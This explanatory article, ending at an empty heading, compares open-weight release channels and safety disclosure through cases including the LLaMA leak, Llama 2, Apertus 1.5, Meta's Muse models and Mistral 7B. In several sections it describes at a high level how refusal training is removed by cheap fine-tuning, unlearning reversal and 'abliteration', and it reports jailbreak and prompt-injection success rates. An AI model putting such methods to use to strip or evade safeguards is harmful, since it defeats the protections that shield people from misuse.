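# How open-weight AI models are released and what developers disclose about their safety testing

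## What an open-weight release is and what each channel controls

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These parameters, called weights, are numbers that together determine what the model outputs for a given input. A large language model has billions of them. Developers set their values by training the model. For text, a program has the model predict the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across a vast body of writing, and the final weights are saved as a set of files. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run or alter the model without the developer's help.

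People often call open-weight models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts publication of the weights alone as an open release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models, wrote the framework jointly. Defining an open release this way seems right for questions of safety, since a person needs only the weights to run the model and change it.

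The same document lists the benefits of such releases. Outside researchers can study a model's internals, which they can't do through a remote interface. A hospital or ministry that has to keep sensitive data on its own premises can run the model there, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt it to their needs. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in November 2025.

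Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, or training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. Developers fine-tune their own models before release to make them answer questions helpfully and refuse some requests. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they rated well. The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and later fine-tuning can change those weights again.

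### One harmful request, sent twice

Suppose a person asks a chatbot hosted on its developer's servers for a working plan to break into a hospital's computer network. Before the request reaches the model, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) checks it and may block it. If the request gets through, the model will probably refuse, because its developer trained it to. If the model complies anyway, a second classifier may catch the answer before the person sees it. The developer also keeps a log, so staff can close the person's account if they notice it has sent twenty variations of the same question, and they can retrain the classifiers on any wording that wasn't caught.

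If the person instead downloads an open-weight model and asks it the same question on their own machine, the developer cannot close an account, screen the prompt or the answer with a classifier, or read a log of the exchange. The model's trained refusal remains because it is part of the downloaded weights.

That refusal is a model-level safeguard, so it comes with every copy of the weights. The classifiers, the log and the account ban are service-level safeguards, which run outside the model, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to rebuild them. A developer can publish a ready-made filter with the weights, though anyone running the model can leave it switched off. Tse and colleagues see some use in publishing one because it prevents accidents, deters unskilled users and gives honest companies a starting point for their own protections.

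Hosted chatbots are vulnerable to attack. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who craft inputs to get around a model's safeguards still succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. But the host can see the attempts and respond. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people misusing its closed Claude models in ways that might have aided biological weapons work. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own hardware, Anthropic would most likely not have known.

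On the evidence so far, the remaining safeguard, refusals trained into the weights, protects well against casual misuse but poorly against anyone determined, because it is cheap to remove. Bengio and colleagues point to evidence that circumventing safeguards is getting cheaper relative to building them, note that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable their safeguards, and judge the available countermeasures immature. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, collect several experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars of computing or less. Toh and Jain argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models, but Z.AI and its co-authors, who favour open release, describe the problem in much the same terms. They add that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens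 a model's refusals by accident.

Refusal training is one of several model-level safeguards, and the others differ in how well they last. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a technique called unlearning. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data appears to last better, since fine-tuning cannot easily restore a capability the model never acquired. Filtering does not stop a user from pasting the missing information into the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool.

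The largest models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They also note that this protection is limited, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the altered version, which people with no particular skill can then download.

### The range of release options

Between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it there are several intermediate arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access that much later work has adopted. (Irene Solaiman wrote the paper at Hugging Face, the company behind the best-known site for hosting open models.)

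1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model. Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced but kept to itself, is an example.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer widens access over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, and studied the risks in between.
3. Hosted: the public uses the model through a website or app on the developer's servers, mostly by typing something in and reading what comes back.
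4. Cloud or API access: outside programs can send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and sometimes fine-tune it, while the weights stay with the developer.
5. Downloadable: the public gets the weights, but the developer holds back other components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: the developer publishes every component, as the BigScience collaboration of over a thousand researchers did with its language model BLOOM.

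Staged release differs from the other levels on the list because it describes timing, and it can end at any of them. Solaiman also treats gating, which means admitting some users and turning others away, as a separate choice that a developer can add to a hosted model, an API or a download.

The largest step on this scale is from the fourth level to the fifth. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, draws on earlier work to list five changes that occur once the weights are public. Access is broader, users can customise the model more deeply, and they can run and adapt it locally. The developer can no longer withdraw access and can no longer monitor or moderate use.

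A company can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but it can't close the model again once others have copied them. Weights can also become public before a company intends to release them. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts.

Because of this asymmetry, Tse and colleagues would allow full release only where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the published model and for versions that people might make by removing its safeguards. They recommend staged, gated or hosted access where the risk is tolerable only with precautions, and no release where it is unacceptable. If a developer discovers after a full release that it misjudged the risk, the framework offers no remedy at the level of the model, which leaves hosting platforms and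 society's other defences to deal with the risk. The developer therefore has to choose the right channel at the time of release.

### Torrents

BitTorrent is a method of distributing large files in which downloaders also supply them to one another. It suits model weights, which can run to hundreds of gigabytes, because the publisher doesn't need a server that can send all of that data to every user.

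To publish a model this way, the developer's software first cuts the files into pieces of equal size and computes a hash of each piece. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a formula derives from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) defines a description of the download made up of these hashes and the file names and lengths. The software then hashes this description to produce the info hash, a 20-byte string that identifies the torrent.

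A magnet link is a line of text containing that info hash. *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008) makes the hash the only mandatory part. The link may also include a display name and the address of a tracker, a server that keeps a list of the people currently sharing the file, but it works without them. So a developer can release a model by posting one line on social media, without specifying where to download it from.

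When a user opens the link, their software uses a tracker, or a directory that the participants maintain, to look for others sharing the same torrent. It gets the description from one or more of them and checks it against the info hash. It then requests pieces from many people at once, in roughly random order, and checks each one against that piece's hash. Once a piece passes, the software announces to the others that it has the piece and can start supplying it. After the developer has sent out one full copy, users can in principle get every piece from each other.

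This design leaves no room for corrections. If the developer changes one weight, the hash of the piece that contains it changes, so the description changes, and so does the info hash. The corrected model is a new torrent with a new link, and the old link goes on fetching the old files. (The same property protects users, since nobody can slip a doctored file into an existing torrent without failing the check.)

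A developer that has released a model by torrent can delete the post and stop supplying its own copy, but the model stays available as long as other people hold all the pieces between them. Torrents do die out when the last holders go offline, as often happens with files that few people want. The developer doesn't control when that happens, and a popular model is the least likely to disappear. There is also no hosting company to complain to about the files themselves. Participants can generally see one another's network addresses but not their names, so the developer has only a limited idea of who has the model.

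### Direct downloads from a hosting site

Most open-weight models reach the public through hosting sites, where a developer uploads the files and anyone can download them from the model's page. Hugging Face hosts over two million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. Each is kept in a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Models*. A repository stores a project's files and a history of the changes to them.

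The main advantage of a hosting site over a torrent is that the developer gets its own page. The page displays the model card, which describes the model's uses, limits and test results. Zhang regards the card as the main way to disclose safety evaluations. The page also displays the licence, which sets the legal terms for using the weights. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it cannot technically prevent them. To enforce it, the developer must discover a breach and then identify who committed it, which is hard if the site has not asked downloaders who they are.

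A developer can also use the page to correct a fault in the weights. Once it uploads a new version, everyone who downloads the model gets the repaired files by default, and the version history shows what changed and when. People who already have the earlier files keep them. The operator of a hosted service can roll out a fix to every user at once, but an open-weight fix works only if people choose to install it, as Tse and colleagues observe. Some have no reason to, including anyone who values the old version because of its fault.

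Taking a model down also has no effect on copies people have already downloaded. The developer can delete the repository, and the hosting company can remove it for breaking the site's rules or in response to a legal demand. Either step stops further downloads from that page, but anyone with a copy can upload the model again, on the same site under another name or elsewhere.

Much of what circulates is modified versions of the original models. Users fine-tune models, merge them with others, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and upload the results, which other users download and modify in turn. Toh and Jain describe how each step dilutes responsibility. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the pages for modified versions often omit the original model's licence restrictions. Developers can embed a hidden pattern, called a watermark, in the weights so that investigators can later tell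 which model a copy came from. Skilled users can defeat watermarks with some effort, and a watermark that survives helps only after somebody has found the copy.

Hosting sites still have some control after the weights are released, perhaps more than developers do. Most users look there first, and a site can remove a dangerous variant that the original developer doesn't know about. It can do little about people who got the files elsewhere.

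### Gated downloads

A gate is a form that users must submit before they can download a model. Hugging Face models have no gate unless the developer adds one. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must then log in and agree to share their username and email address with the developer. The developer may also add its own terms and extra fields, such as questions about the applicant's employer, country and intended use, or a checkbox to accept a non-commercial licence. Each application covers one person, not a whole organisation.

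Under automatic approval, the default setting, the user gets the files immediately after submitting the form, so the gate collects names but doesn't turn anyone away. Under manual approval, the request waits until the developer accepts or rejects it, and a rejected user cannot apply again. Developers with stricter requirements can screen applicants outside the site and use a script to send back the decisions, as Meta did when it first released Llama 2. Developers can also block users whose network address places them in the European Union, an option meant for licences that exclude the EU.

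The gate also lets the developer download a list of applicants, with each person's username, full name, email address, request status and request time. Together with the form's wording on that date, the list documents who accepted which terms. If the developer later traces a misused copy to someone on the list, it has the name of a person who agreed not to do what they did, which a torrent or an ungated page would not have provided. But the names are only as reliable as the accounts behind them, and someone who wants to stay hidden can presumably register with a throwaway address.

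Developers may revoke an approved user's access at any time, but this only stops the user from downloading the files again. The user keeps any files already downloaded and can pass them on to people who never filled in the form, accepted the terms or appeared on any list. The best-known example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023. Solaiman judged gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" because researchers share things within their circles and a developer cannot watch for shared passwords or forwarded files. She still saw some use in gating because it makes a model harder to spread. Another drawback is that the developer decides who counts as a legitimate user.

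### What a developer-run service keeps

All three channels put the weights on someone else's machine, whereas a service run by the developer keeps the files under the developer's control and lets users only send requests and receive answers. Toh and Jain write that this allows the operator to monitor use, limit how many requests a person may send, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and retire the model. Researchers have shown that customers can weaken a model's refusals when a service lets them fine-tune it, but the operator can detect the change and shut off the modified model.

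The operator also has a limited view, because it sees the requests but not what the customer does with the answers, and two people can share one account. The comparison below shows the controls each channel makes possible, though many developers don't use all of them.

| Control | Torrent | Direct download | Gated download | Developer-run service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify users | No, network addresses at most | Not by default | Yes for applicants, not for people they pass the files to | Yes, account holders |
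| Refuse users | No | No | Before download, if approval is manual | At any time |
| Attach documents | Only inside the original bundle | Yes, and revise them later | Yes, and require acceptance of terms | Yes, and revise them later |
| Correct the file | No, a corrected file is a new torrent | For future downloads | For future downloads | For every user at once |
| Withdraw it | No | From that page only | From that page only | Yes |
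| Monitor use | No | No | No | Yes |
| Enforce terms | In court, if the user can be found | In court, if the user can be found | In court, against a named applicant; can block further downloads | By suspending the account, and in court |

A gated download is better than the other downloads for identifying and refusing users, and somewhat better for enforcing terms. It is no better than an ungated page for monitoring and withdrawal. Someone worried about a determined attacker will therefore see little difference between the three kinds of download, but may reasonably think that requiring a form and recording names is worthwhile if they are also worried about careless or opportunistic users.

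### Disclosure is a separate choice

How a developer releases a model does not determine how much it tells the public about the model's safety. Solaiman separates three things that a release may include: access to the model itself, material that helps outsiders analyse its risks, and material that helps them reproduce it. The risk material includes evaluation results and accounts of how the developer chose its data. A developer can publish the weights without any of this material, and can also publish all of it for a model that outsiders cannot access.

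A torrent can hold any number of files, so a developer could bundle a hundred-page safety report with the weights, and every user would receive it. Mistral AI released Mistral 7B by torrent in 2023 without a safety report, though the channel did not prevent it from including one. A gate restricts who gets the model, but a developer can require manual approval and a long form and still write nothing on the model card about what its tests found, or whether it ran any.

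The channel affects whether a disclosure can change after release. A report inside a torrent stays as it was on the day of release, but a developer can revise a model card on a hosting site at any time. This lets the developer add new results, but it also means that safety results on the page today may not have been there when the first users downloaded the weights. A reader has to check the version history or an archived copy of the page to find out whether the developer practised upfront disclosure, that is, published its safety results and moderation choices together with the weights.

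### Two kinds of safety evaluation

The results that a developer might disclose come mostly from two kinds of test, one of which measures refusals. Testers send the model a set of harmful requests and count how many it declines. In a tougher version, testers reword the requests in ways that people have used to get around refusals. Careful testers also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

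The other kind measures dangerous capabilities, meaning whether the model could help someone do serious harm if it didn't refuse. Zhang distinguishes three methods, which developers use mainly to test for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Automated assessments give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results, which is cheap and easy to repeat. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and judge how useful its help would be to an attacker. Human uplift trials compare how well two groups do a task, one with access to the model and one without. These trials come closest to measuring what the model adds, but they cost considerably more.

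A hosted model's refusal rate indicates fairly directly what users will get from it, but an open-weight model's refusal rate describes the weights as released, before anyone modifies them. That is still useful to a company that plans to build a product on the model and keep its safeguards, but it indicates very little about what an attacker could do. Toh and Jain go further, arguing that no evaluation of the original model applies to later modified versions.

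Capability tests have a related weakness, because testers may mistake a model's refusal to answer for low capability. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to estimate the greatest capability that a well-resourced group could get from a model by modifying its weights. The most direct way is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer retrains its own model before release as an attacker might, then tests the result. According to research they cite, removing safeguards tends to increase dangerous capability more in larger models. If this holds, tests of the unmodified model will understate the risk most for the largest models.

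A high score on such a test doesn't settle whether to release a model, because that depends on the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. A low score is harder to interpret. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that wrongly takes a low score as reassurance can still add a filter to a hosted model or shut the service down.

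## LLaMA: access by application and the leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to people who applied. Applicants filled in a Google Form, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* lists researchers, government officials and members of civil society as eligible. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Meta decided case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use.

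It is unclear how closely Meta checked applicants. More than three months later, two US senators were still asking how many people it had approved and by what criteria. In any case, each approved person received a full copy of the files and could pass it on.

On Friday 3 March, a week after applications opened, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. The date comes from a report in The Verge, reproduced in Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, and CyberScoop also gives Friday. Tech Newsday dates the post to Thursday evening and adds that it contained the smallest and largest models, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. The files presumably came from someone Meta had approved. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, next to the application form, saying it would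 save bandwidth.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement reported by Boughedda for Investing.com, the company said it had shared LLaMA so that researchers could help evaluate and improve such models, and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also sent takedown requests under US copyright law to have links to the weights removed from GitHub.

### The argument over the leak

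The released versions of LLaMA were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to hold a conversation or refuse requests. They therefore had no built-in safeguards against misuse when the leak bypassed the application process.

Some critics thought Meta should never have distributed the weights. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, disagreed, arguing that earlier open models such as BLOOM had so far done much more good than harm and that the leak had left honest researchers worse off than dishonest ones. It gave the example of a Stanford team that had fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. The team was withholding Alpaca's weights while it discussed the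 matter with Meta, though anyone willing to ignore the licence could download LLaMA from the torrent.

The dispute reached Congress on 6 June 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The two led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They called the leak predictable and wrote that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment before the release. As evidence that LLaMA's protections were weak, they pointed out that it wrote a note posing as someone's son who needs money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

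That comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a base model against a finished product. The letter's evidence of harm is also thin. The senators cited people using LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, but otherwise mostly described what spammers and criminals might do. Their criticism of Meta's disclosure was stronger. They pointed out that the model card and research paper gave few details of safety testing beyond measurements of bias, while OpenAI had published much more about GPT-4. The paper also measured toxic language and truthfulness, but not whether LLaMA would help with a crime. Meta had therefore told the public less about misuse than OpenAI had, even though only Meta was distributing its model's weights.

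The senators conceded that open access helps outsiders find and fix faults, and that concentrating AI in a few firms could entrench those firms. They asked whether Meta had considered offering researchers an API or a restricted environment on its own servers, whether it had rules for when a model is too capable to release, and whether it would publish its risk assessment. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science but declined to comment further.

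### Llama 2: a licence and a safety account

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter. People no longer had to be researchers to get it, but they still had to fill in a form with their details and accept a licence and an acceptable-use policy. The licence allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

The larger change was in disclosure. On the day of the release, Touvron, Martin and colleagues published *Llama 2* (2023), a long paper with a full section on safety. It describes three kinds of safety training for the chat versions. Meta first fine-tuned them on examples of safe answers to hostile prompts, then trained them further on people's judgements of which answers were safer. Finally, it had them answer prompts with a safety instruction attached and trained them to give similar answers without it.

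Over 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation. Meta tracked progress by counting how many prompts each tester found per hour that made the model break its guidelines. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Meta also held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team that model sufficiently.

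The paper says much less about dangerous capabilities. It reports in one sentence that Meta tested whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings were marginal and had been mitigated. It gives no tasks or scores, so readers cannot judge what "marginal" meant. It also reports no tests of the chat models after hostile fine-tuning. An attacker did not need to fine-tune the chat models, because Meta also published the base models, which had none of this safety training.

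### What a gate can be for

Meta's initial application process was meant to keep the weights among approved people, which fails if a single recipient shares them. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the files on, the chance that none of them does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The developer can improve the odds by approving fewer people, but then fewer researchers benefit. The real risk is probably higher than any one applicant's intentions suggest, because people within laboratories share accounts and files.

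A leak does less damage to an access process that records users' agreement to terms, as Llama 2's did, because the developer still has a record of what everyone else agreed to. That record is useful only if the developer is prepared to act on it.

Gates can also exclude regions. For example, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that accept images withholds rights from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Blocking EU network addresses at the gate enforces this only roughly, because an address shows where a connection comes from rather than where a company is based, and users can disguise it. Regional exclusion does not keep the model out of the region, and is probably best understood as a way for a developer to limit its legal exposure.

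Some developers may only want to slow a model's spread. LLaMA's application process delayed wider access by about a week. That could matter if approved researchers used the time to find a serious fault, but it makes little difference to a patient attacker. This is a problem for proposals such as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which would tie openness to demonstrated safety and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse. If the threat is serious enough to justify vetting, requiring an application before download is a weak restriction, and offering the model through a developer-run service would be a better one.

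Nobody appears to have published a count of how often gated weights become available elsewhere without the gate, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Some involve permitted redistribution rather than leaks. Llama 2's licence allows redistribution if a copy of the licence goes with the files, and Nous Research, a group that fine-tunes open models, uploaded ungated copies to Hugging Face. A user could then download Llama 2 without giving Meta a name. The licence terms still applied, but Meta had no record that the user had accepted them.

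### Apertus 1.5: a gate that records consent

ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Access on Hugging Face is gated, though nobody expects the gate to stop the weights from spreading. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that the gate records each user's assent to an acceptable-use policy and lets the project send updates to deployers, which should help corrected versions reach people who already have the old files.

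The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files. A user can therefore lawfully upload a copy without the gate, as with Llama 2.

The project's safety testing fits this arrangement, because the team assumes attackers can remove refusals. Before release, the team made an "abliterated" version of each candidate model by suppressing the internal pattern of activity that produces refusals. They then tested by hand whether these versions would be useful for weapons, other dual-use work or child sexual abuse, and gave outside evaluators access to them. A sufficiently bad result could block the release.

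Xu and colleagues publish the ordinary safety scores in detail, including unflattering ones. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct requests but 31.5% of requests that used a human-written jailbreak. The average was 26.5%, compared with 1.6% for Qwen3.5 9B, a similarly sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability rather than their safety training. They also report a drawback of that training. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model's refusals rose from 3.6% to 81.5% during the last stages of training, though they accept that some of those requests deserve refusal.

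The results of the manual tests are harder to get. The team withholds its criteria because they could help malicious users, and provides the review report only on request. This seems defensible, but it means the general public sees the refusal scores and has to take the more important capability findings largely on trust.

### Meta without a gate

Meta has since moved further from vetting who can download its models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that on 10 August 2026 Meta released under Apache 2.0 a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, designed to carry out multi-step tasks on a personal computer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls it Meta's first open-weight release in 16 months and its first under that licence. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives a command for downloading the files and does not mention applying for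 access.

The card includes safety results, though they mostly concern risks to the user. When tested, the model revealed personal information in the wrong context 26.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for Google's similarly sized Gemma4-31B and 53.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. Attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 28.4% of the time, a rate that was again between those of the other two models. Meta lists refusal of harmful requests first among the risks it evaluated, but the card has no refusal score. Some of the testing also covered the model combined with input and output filters, which people who download the weights may not use.

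Meta rates Muse Glimmer's risk as "moderate or lower" in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control. It inferred the cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings from those of Muse Spark, a larger Meta model that had received the same ratings and is generally more capable. For chemistry and biology, Meta ran tests and based its conclusion partly on marginal risk. Muse Glimmer performed about as well as other models of its size and worse than larger open-weight models, so Meta judged that its release was unlikely to enable new threats.

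The card's scores broadly support this, with some qualifications. The only larger model in the comparison is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Muse Glimmer scores clearly lower than Kimi K3 on most of the tests, but only slightly lower on questions about laboratory protocols (80.2% against 81.9%). The card also includes no result for a version retrained to remove its safeguards. The comparison with what people can already download may well be enough for a model this size, but it would be less reassuring for a model near the frontier.

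On 15 October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) said that the company could not rule out "high risk" capabilities in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity when it tested version 1.1 without mitigations. Meta released that version after adding several layers of protection, which it judged had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. When a model's weights are published, Meta can rely only on the model-level layers.

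Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) acknowledges that open weights need separate consideration. Meta gave the model extra safety training and concluded that it met the company's thresholds for release. The licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that businesses with over $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before selling access to the model. Meta put detailed safety results in the model card on the day of release, but the full evaluation report was still only "available soon" when the weights became public.

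## Mistral 7B: release by torrent without a safety report

In September 2023 Mistral AI, a French start-up whose founders had come from Google and Meta, posted a magnet link on Twitter to a torrent of Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It was the company's first public model. The weights came under the Apache 2.0 licence, and people could download them without applying.

Mistral presented the model as an alternative to Meta's Llama 2. It published a blog post in favour of open AI development alongside the torrent, but no safety results. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* drew attention to the use of a torrent, which stays available for as long as anyone keeps sharing it.

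### What the prompts showed

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 prompts with Mistral 7B's answers and described the results on Twitter. 404 Media also tested the model. Some harmful answers were political, such as accounts of the benefits of ethnic cleansing or of how to bring back racial segregation in the United States. Others were instructions for suicide, killing a spouse, or making an illegal drug and finding the ingredients.

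The model also refused some requests, though not consistently. It explained how to attack a woman in the street, but when 404 Media asked how to beat a wife, it declined and suggested a therapist. It rejected the premise of a question about keeping Jewish people out of higher education, but accepted the premise of one about the benefits of ethnic cleansing in the Yugoslav wars.

Röttger's list is good evidence that Mistral 7B can produce such answers, since one example would be enough and anyone with the weights can repeat the test. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model does so. If the 178 prompts had been drawn at random from the harmful requests that users actually send, the share of bad answers would probably be within about 7 percentage points of the true rate. Röttger presumably chose his prompts to look for failures, so that margin doesn't apply to his list. 404 Media also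 reports no results for other models on the same prompts, which leaves open how much worse Mistral 7B was than its rivals.

The list doesn't establish marginal risk either. Advocates of open models would reply that a chatbot only repeats what is already on the internet, and 404 Media largely accepted this. It added that a Google search for ways to kill one's wife puts a domestic violence hotline first, so search companies also choose how to respond. Most of the practical instructions probably added little risk. The more plausible harm is to someone in crisis using a product built on the model. For that person, it matters a good deal whether the reply gives instructions or a helpline, even if the instructions are easy to find elsewhere.

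### Röttger's complaint

Röttger told 404 Media that his biggest issue was that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He left open whether Mistral had skipped safety tests or had run them and kept the results private. He said that if the company had meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit about that from the start. He thought a well-funded organisation releasing a model that many people would probably use had a responsibility to be open about its safety "or lack thereof", especially when it was comparing that model with Llama 2, where safety had been a key design principle.

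Röttger's complaint is narrower than the article's headline suggests. In the remarks that 404 Media quotes, he doesn't say that Mistral should have withheld the weights, restricted access to them or trained the model to refuse more. Mistral could have largely met his objection with a sentence or two on the day of release.

At some point after Röttger's tweets, Mistral added a note to its release page about Mistral 7B Instruct, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Mistral called this version a quick demonstration and wrote that it "does not have any moderation mechanism". The company added that it looked forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails. It put a similar line on the model's Hugging Face page, also after the initial release.

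A company that downloaded the model on the first day therefore had no warning from Mistral. The later note was unlikely to reach people who had only the torrent.

### What "unmoderated" means

Mistral published both a base model and an Instruct version, and "unmoderated" means something different for each. The base model, like the original LLaMA and base models in general, is unmoderated in the sense that it has not been trained to decline requests. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as if writing an exam paper. When it refuses, it is imitating refusals in its training text.

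For an instruction-tuned model, the word means that the developer left out the kind of refusal training that Meta gave the Llama 2 chat models. According to *Mistral 7B*, the company's paper on the model, Mistral fine-tuned the Instruct version on instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face and used no proprietary data. The paper describes the result as a simple and preliminary demonstration. The model's occasional refusals probably came from those datasets, because public collections of this kind often include some refusals of harmful requests. If so, Mistral hadn't designed the model's inconsistent tendency to refuse. The company's note was still accurate, in that Mistral had built no moderation into the model.

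404 Media attributes the harmful answers to the base model and doesn't discuss Instruct separately. But the answers included seven numbered steps and a referral to a therapist, which are more typical of an instruction-tuned model, so the testers may well have been using Instruct. Which model they used matters for the comparison with Llama 2. Instruct was much less guarded than Llama 2's chat models, but someone who wanted a model with no safety training could already fill in Meta's form and download a Llama 2 base model.

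### Mistral's case

In the blog post accompanying the release, Mistral called community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias". It also argued that open models would protect against misuse of AI, because public institutions and private companies could audit them for flaws.

Röttger's list partly supports this argument. An outsider examined the model soon after its release without asking permission, and Mistral later changed its documentation. But he could have sent the same prompts to a hosted chatbot, whose operator could then have changed the model for everyone. An audit of a model released by torrent can only warn people, because the developer can't change copies they have already downloaded. The argument also addresses only why a developer should publish weights, and doesn't justify keeping quiet about its own tests.

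Mistral also argues that whoever deploys the model is responsible for moderation. Jiang and colleagues develop this argument in the guardrails section of their paper, which cites votes counted on 6 October 2023 and so came out more than a week after the torrent. They offer an optional system prompt, text that a deployer places before each user's message, which tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. With this prompt, the Instruct model declined all 175 unsafe requests.

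The system prompt made the model slightly less useful. On MT-Bench, a test that scores the quality of a chatbot's replies out of 10, Instruct averaged 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's, and 6.38 with the one Meta wrote for Llama 2. Jiang and colleagues also show Instruct correctly explaining how to end a process on a Linux computer, which a Llama 2 chat model refused to do. Each model was using its own system prompt.

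The model refused all 175 requests, but even if those requests were a random sample, its true failure rate could be up to about 1.7%. Jiang and colleagues don't explain where the requests came from or whether any were worded to get around refusals. They also don't report a refusal rate for the model without the system prompt. That rate would be the most relevant to Röttger's complaint, because it would show how the model behaves when people download it and do nothing further.

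Jiang and colleagues also suggest that deployers use Instruct itself as a filter. It can label a prompt or an answer as acceptable or place it in one of three categories: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. The deployer decides which categories to block. On Mistral's own test set, which had equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the filter let through 95.6% of the acceptable prompts. Of all the prompts it let through, 99.4% were acceptable, which implies that it missed fewer than 1 in 100 of the adversarial prompts.

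Both tools are service-level safeguards, so people running their own copy of the model can leave them out. They could still be useful to a company building a customer service chatbot, if it knows it needs them. Leaving moderation to deployers therefore makes it more important for the developer to disclose at release what it has left for them to do.

### The torrents that followed

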